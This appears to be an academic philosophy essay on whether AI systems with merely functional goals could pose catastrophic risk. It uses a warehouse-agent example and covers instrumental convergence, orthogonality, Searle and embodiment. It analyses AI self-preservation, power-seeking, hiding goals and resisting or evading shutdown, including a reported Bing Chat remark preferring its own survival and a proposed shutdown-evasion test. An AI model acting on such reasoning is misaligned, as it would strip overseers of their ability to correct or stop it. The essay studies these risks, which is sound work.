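An agent that can act through other people threatens them only if it has some reason to work against them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave an early argument that it would. He predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. Bostrom and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith developed the argument, and Tarsney has examined its logic. In outline, it has four premises:

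1. The system has a goal.
2. The goal conflicts with what people want.
3. The goal gives the system reason to adopt instrumental goals, such as staying in operation.
4. The system can plan and act well enough to succeed when people resist.

A functional goal is enough for some of these premises but not for all of them:

| Premise | Functional goal | Knowledge of the world | Content or consciousness |
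|---|---|---|---|
| The system has a goal | Enough | Hardly any | Unnecessary |
| The goal conflicts with what people want | Enough | Hardly any | Unnecessary in the system |
| The goal leads to instrumental goals | Necessary but not enough | Some, about what a shutdown would change | Unnecessary if the system's states can track such facts without being about them |
| The system succeeds against resistance | Necessary but not enough | A great deal, about people, software and institutions | Necessary only if good planning depends on them |

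### A goal that conflicts with ours

Recent work on AI risk often defines agents by their behaviour. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call agency "observable goal-directed behavior", giving the example of a chess program that reliably heads for checkmate whatever its opponent does. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, say that a system's degree of agency depends on how strongly it pursues goals, how intelligent it is and how much it can do in the world.

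Tarsney seems to require more, since he describes agents roughly as systems with beliefs about the world and goals in it. But his mathematics represents an agent's final goals only as a utility function, which an agent has if it makes the choices the function recommends. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, allows for an "optimization process" in which nothing works like a human belief or desire. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their argument for the risk, mention that at least one of them thinks current language models literally have beliefs, desires and intentions, but their joint argument doesn't depend on whether the others agree.

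Two goals conflict if they can't both be achieved, and this can happen even if the system's states aren't about anything. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Stuart Russell's explanation of how such conflicts arise. If a system optimises a score that depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose the warehouse owner scores the agent only on how often the shelves hold at least 500 boxes. A reserve of 100 boxes cuts the chance of a shortage in any week from 8% to 4%, and each further hundred halves it again. The agent always gains by ordering another hundred, so it keeps ordering until it runs out of money or space, which the owner cares about but which don't affect the score.

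Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is meant to show that we can't count on a very intelligent system to see that this is foolish. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests "efficiency" as a better word. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

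In 2022 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape human control relies on general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to reconsider one's goals. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which doesn't include that ability. A system with general intelligence might therefore reconsider a goal such as making more paper clips.

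This is a fair warning against switching between the two senses. But instrumental intelligence may be enough for a system to defeat people if it covers enough subjects, and a system that reconsiders its goals might not end up with ours. Müller and Cannon accept that merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage. It remains an open question whether a system can have such broad skill without being able to question its goals, but the answer has little to do with whether it has a body.

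### Why so many goals favour staying in operation

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, applies Russell's point about fetching the coffee to a chess robot, which can't play chess while it is off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the reasoning to resources. The robot could use more computing power to run its algorithms, and more money to buy chess books and hire tutors. A system can also protect itself by spreading copies of itself to different places.

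*AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) describes such tendencies only as "analogous to human drives". Bostrom thinks even the word "drive" is unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return keeps people out of trouble that would interfere with many of their goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. If a program stays in operation for the same kind of reason, Di Paolo's point that a program doesn't care about its own existence doesn't refute this premise.

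Tarsney's version requires few assumptions about the goal. He defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. Suppose the warehouse shelves could end the month full, half full or empty, each with a one-in-three chance if the agent is off. If it stays on, it can move up to 20 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If full shelves score 1, half-full shelves 0.5 and empty shelves 0, the expected score is 0.5 with the agent off and 0.7 with it on.

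An agent with the opposite scores, which prefers empty shelves, faces the same choice between 0.5 and 0.7. Tarsney proves that when an option widens the range of outcomes in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility will choose it, unless it is indifferent between all the outcomes. In this example, the agent would even accept up to about a 29% chance of the outcome it likes least if it otherwise stayed on, since 0.71 × 0.7 is about 0.5.

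The proof treats the outcomes only as labels. The agent would still prefer to stay on if "full shelves" were replaced with "a reading of 500", so it makes no difference here whether the goal is about boxes or the number. But the agent does have to respond to what a shutdown would change. A thermostat has a minimal functional goal, but it never resists being unplugged, because no part of it registers the person reaching for the plug. The warehouse agent would need a state that changes when the owner emails the staff that the ordering software will be turned off on Friday, and that affects what the agent does on Thursday. This state would guide the agent even if a sceptic denied that it was about the shutdown.

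The form of the goal gives good reasons to doubt how much this premise predicts. Carlsmith wrote that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replies that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends, its usefulness follows too easily to be interesting. Tarsney avoids this problem by defining power without reference to the agent's own ends, but his definition often leaves the options unranked.

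Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can either rule one out and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one should rule that one out, which makes a good result certain. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise its chance, which gives the agent a 1/2 chance of a good result instead of 1/3. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing which kind of agent it is. Similarly, an agent that is content with any stock of paper clips above 500 may mostly want protection against a few disasters, while one that wants as many paper clips as possible has reason to bet on a few extreme outcomes.

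David Thorstad argues that earlier theorems about power-seeking don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. As Tarsney explains, those theorems typically assume that the agent maximises a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less. One also divides the world into separate regions, with fixed rules for how resources grow in each. An agent that reliably acts to keep shelves full need not have a goal of that form. It might also be so averse to certain actions, such as deceiving its owner, that it avoids them even when they would help fill the shelves. So even strong evidence that an agent has a functional goal doesn't establish that it will seek power.

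### From harm to catastrophe

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows for recovery. Slammer and the trading programs did far less harm than that, partly because none of them changed their behaviour when people tried to stop them. To do more harm, a system has to anticipate resistance, so it needs knowledge of the world as well as a goal.

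An AI also needs ways to act. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot affect anything. They think an AI confined to the internet could still affect the world, since the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. If robots weren't good enough yet, the AI could pay people to complete tasks, influence political leaders or hack into infrastructure. While it was weaker than its opponents, it would have reason to hide its goals.

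All of this takes a detailed grasp of how people and computer systems behave. MIRI concedes that an AI might need humanlike consciousness to plan as well as people do, because nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. If it does, an unconscious agent will plan worse than people, and tests of planning will show this without settling whether the agent is conscious.

Even a capable system in conflict with people might not destroy them. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to a critic's comparison with countries, which often have conflicting goals without wiping one another out. They reply that countries keep the peace partly because each can hurt the other, and that people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. One party's power doesn't always reduce another's, though. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each could get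 any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the pizza, but only because the others would give way. When the parties want different things and won't defer, one side's power limits the other's.

Tarsney mentions several reasons an AI's success might be catastrophic. Humanity might lose its power over its own future, which could be terrible in itself. The AI's final goal might be ruinous, such as turning the solar system into paper clips. Or the best means of gaining power might be to kill or enslave people. In the warehouse case, the goal of keeping 500 boxes in stock is not ruinous, so the danger would have to come from the loss of control or from the means. Both depend on how far the agent would go to secure its target, and a functional description covers that.

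### Searle's demand for a real motive

The philosopher John Searle rejected the whole argument in an October 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Since 1980 he had argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to match Chinese characters with other Chinese characters, producing sensible replies without understanding a word. In the review he concluded that computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations. Häggström's *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* quotes his main claim that, if we worry about a malicious superintelligence, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real". Searle thought only a conscious being could have such a real motivation.

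Searle thought unconscious machines could be dangerous. He found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone in sight. He denied only that computers could set out to do this from their own desires.

Häggström doesn't accept the Chinese room argument, but he grants it here to show that the conclusion about risk doesn't follow. Searle admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström uses the term "z-desire" (z for "zombie") for whatever plays the part of a desire in such a duplicate. People can form new desires, including the desire to wipe out humanity, so their duplicates can form new z-desires and act on them.

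His more ordinary example is a chess program that improves by playing against itself. It adjusts the numbers it uses to evaluate positions, and may come to score a position higher when both rooks are on the same file and the pawns are arranged in a certain way. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. The rooks end up on the same squares whether or not Searle is right that the program doesn't really want them there. The programmers did give the program its overall aim of winning. But the risk argument doesn't require more independence than this, since a system could also form the instrumental goal of removing people while pursuing an aim that somebody gave it.

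Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, answers more bluntly that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He quotes a passage in which Searle calls behaviour irrelevant if the inner processes that produce it are wrong. Searle was writing there about building an artificial brain, and his standard is reasonable for that purpose, but the safety of someone standing in front of a self-driving car depends on what the car does.

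The MIRI essay makes a similar reply about Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Searle said that Deep Blue hadn't literally played chess, because it wasn't conscious of doing so. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue controls. That person would care what Deep Blue tends to bring about and how well it does so, not whether it counts as a chess player. The essay also quotes a footnote in which Bostrom says that machines could have "true intentionality" but that this seems irrelevant to his concerns.

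Searle is right that malice affects behaviour. A malicious person may go out of their way to hurt someone who poses no obstacle, while an indifferent system has no reason to. People would therefore be safer from an indifferent system if they stayed out of its way and had nothing it could use. But Bostrom is writing about indifferent systems, and he argues that people will often be in their way.

Some writers do assume what Searle attacks. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion include consciousness, sentience or similar mental states in their idea of an AI out of control. One of these papers predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues complain that authors tend to assume machine consciousness without showing how it could arise. Searle's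 objection counts against such papers, but not against arguments that rely only on functional goals.

### A role-played wish to survive

A language model can behave as if it had a motive by playing a character who has one. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model may give answers that fit its earlier ones without ever choosing an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object. Similarly, the model keeps a range of characters open rather than committing to one, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

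In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". Shanahan and colleagues explain that models learn from text in which human characters fear death and science-fiction computers attack people to protect themselves. They don't think the words come from a conscious being with a need to survive, but they conclude that an agent playing such a part could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat, particularly if it could send email or use a bank account. A user who sent money to a real account would still lose it if the agent was only playing a role.

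The risk argument requires a role that lasts long enough to carry out a plan. A character that disappears when the conversation ends won't complete a plan that takes weeks. The warehouse agent's memory and standing instructions could maintain a role for much longer, and further training could turn a temporary role into a stable tendency. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models before reinforcement learning, and they suggest that the distinction between a model and its characters may start to break down afterwards. They also cite an experiment in which some forms of training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

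It is also unclear what a disembodied character would try to preserve. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that it might be the servers it runs on, the process serving all its users, a single conversation, or a saved state that someone could restart later. Bostrom similarly expects software agents, which can copy themselves, to care less about any particular copy than about keeping their final goals. An owner might persuade a character that identified with its saved state to accept a shutdown by promising to keep the file, but that promise would not persuade one that identified with the running process. So the details of the role can matter a good deal in practice, even if the wish to survive is not real in Searle's sense.

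### A dilemma for the embodiment critic

Suppose the owner could give the warehouse agent whatever grounding the embodiment critic thinks it lacks. If the grounded agent would behave the same way as the original in every situation, the original is just as dangerous, and the critic has shown only that the original's states lack meaning. If the two would behave differently in some situation, grounding changes what the agent can do or tends to do, so the critic is making a testable claim about capability or behaviour.

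Dreyfus mostly accepted the second description, since he expected ungrounded programs to fail. Theories that make content depend on a system's history often fit the first, because they allow two networks to behave identically but differ in meaning. The dilemma prevents a critic from using a theory about meaning to reassure people about behaviour, though it doesn't refute either kind of theory.

A critic can fairly reply that meaning helps to explain behaviour, so one couldn't remove it and leave the behaviour unchanged. A shop assistant who wants boxes on the shelf will go and look when the display seems wrong, borrow stock from another branch, and send back a delivery of empty cartons. These actions are all directed at the boxes rather than at any particular signal. In his theory of representation, Shea similarly attributes content to a system's states partly to explain how the system reaches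 the same outcome in varied circumstances.

On this view, an agent trained on text and a stock number has learned responses that work only while the number matches the boxes. When the two no longer match, nothing redirects the agent toward the boxes. The critic can add that an attempt to take control from people would be full of unfamiliar situations, because no agent has been able to practise one from start to finish. The critic would therefore expect an agent without grounding to lose track of its goal during the attempt.

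I think this is the critic's best answer, but it is a prediction about behaviour and so accepts one side of the dilemma. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent may keep pursuing the intended goal, competently pursue another one, or break down, and only a breakdown protects people. Bengio and colleagues worry about systems that behave well in safety testing but pursue something else in use, as the coin-collecting agent did. Other agents do break down, like the sphere-following agent that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down. The critic would have to show that a lack of grounding leads to breakdown rather than competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

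An agent can also be fragile in one area and reliable in another. An agent that fails to notice a leaking roof may still know a lot about contracts, passwords and how to write a persuasive letter, because its training text contained many examples of them. It could therefore be good at persuading its owner not to shut it down.

The reply also gives the critic's opponents an argument. If meaning explains why behaviour stays directed at a goal, then a bodiless agent that keeps pursuing its goal through many unexpected changes probably has states with meaning. Its success would be evidence against the claim that systems without bodies can't have grounded goals.

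An owner could test the reply by comparing an agent trained only on text with one also trained on camera footage and real deliveries. Both would face the same unfamiliar faults, such as a scanner that counts every box twice or a supplier that starts selling by the carton. In a closed simulation, the owner would also block their orders and announce a shutdown, to see whether they got around either one. If the text-trained agent failed both kinds of test, the critic would have good evidence that grounding matters for safety. If it failed to keep the shelves stocked but still got around the blocks, its lack of grounding would make it worse at managing stock but no easier to stop.
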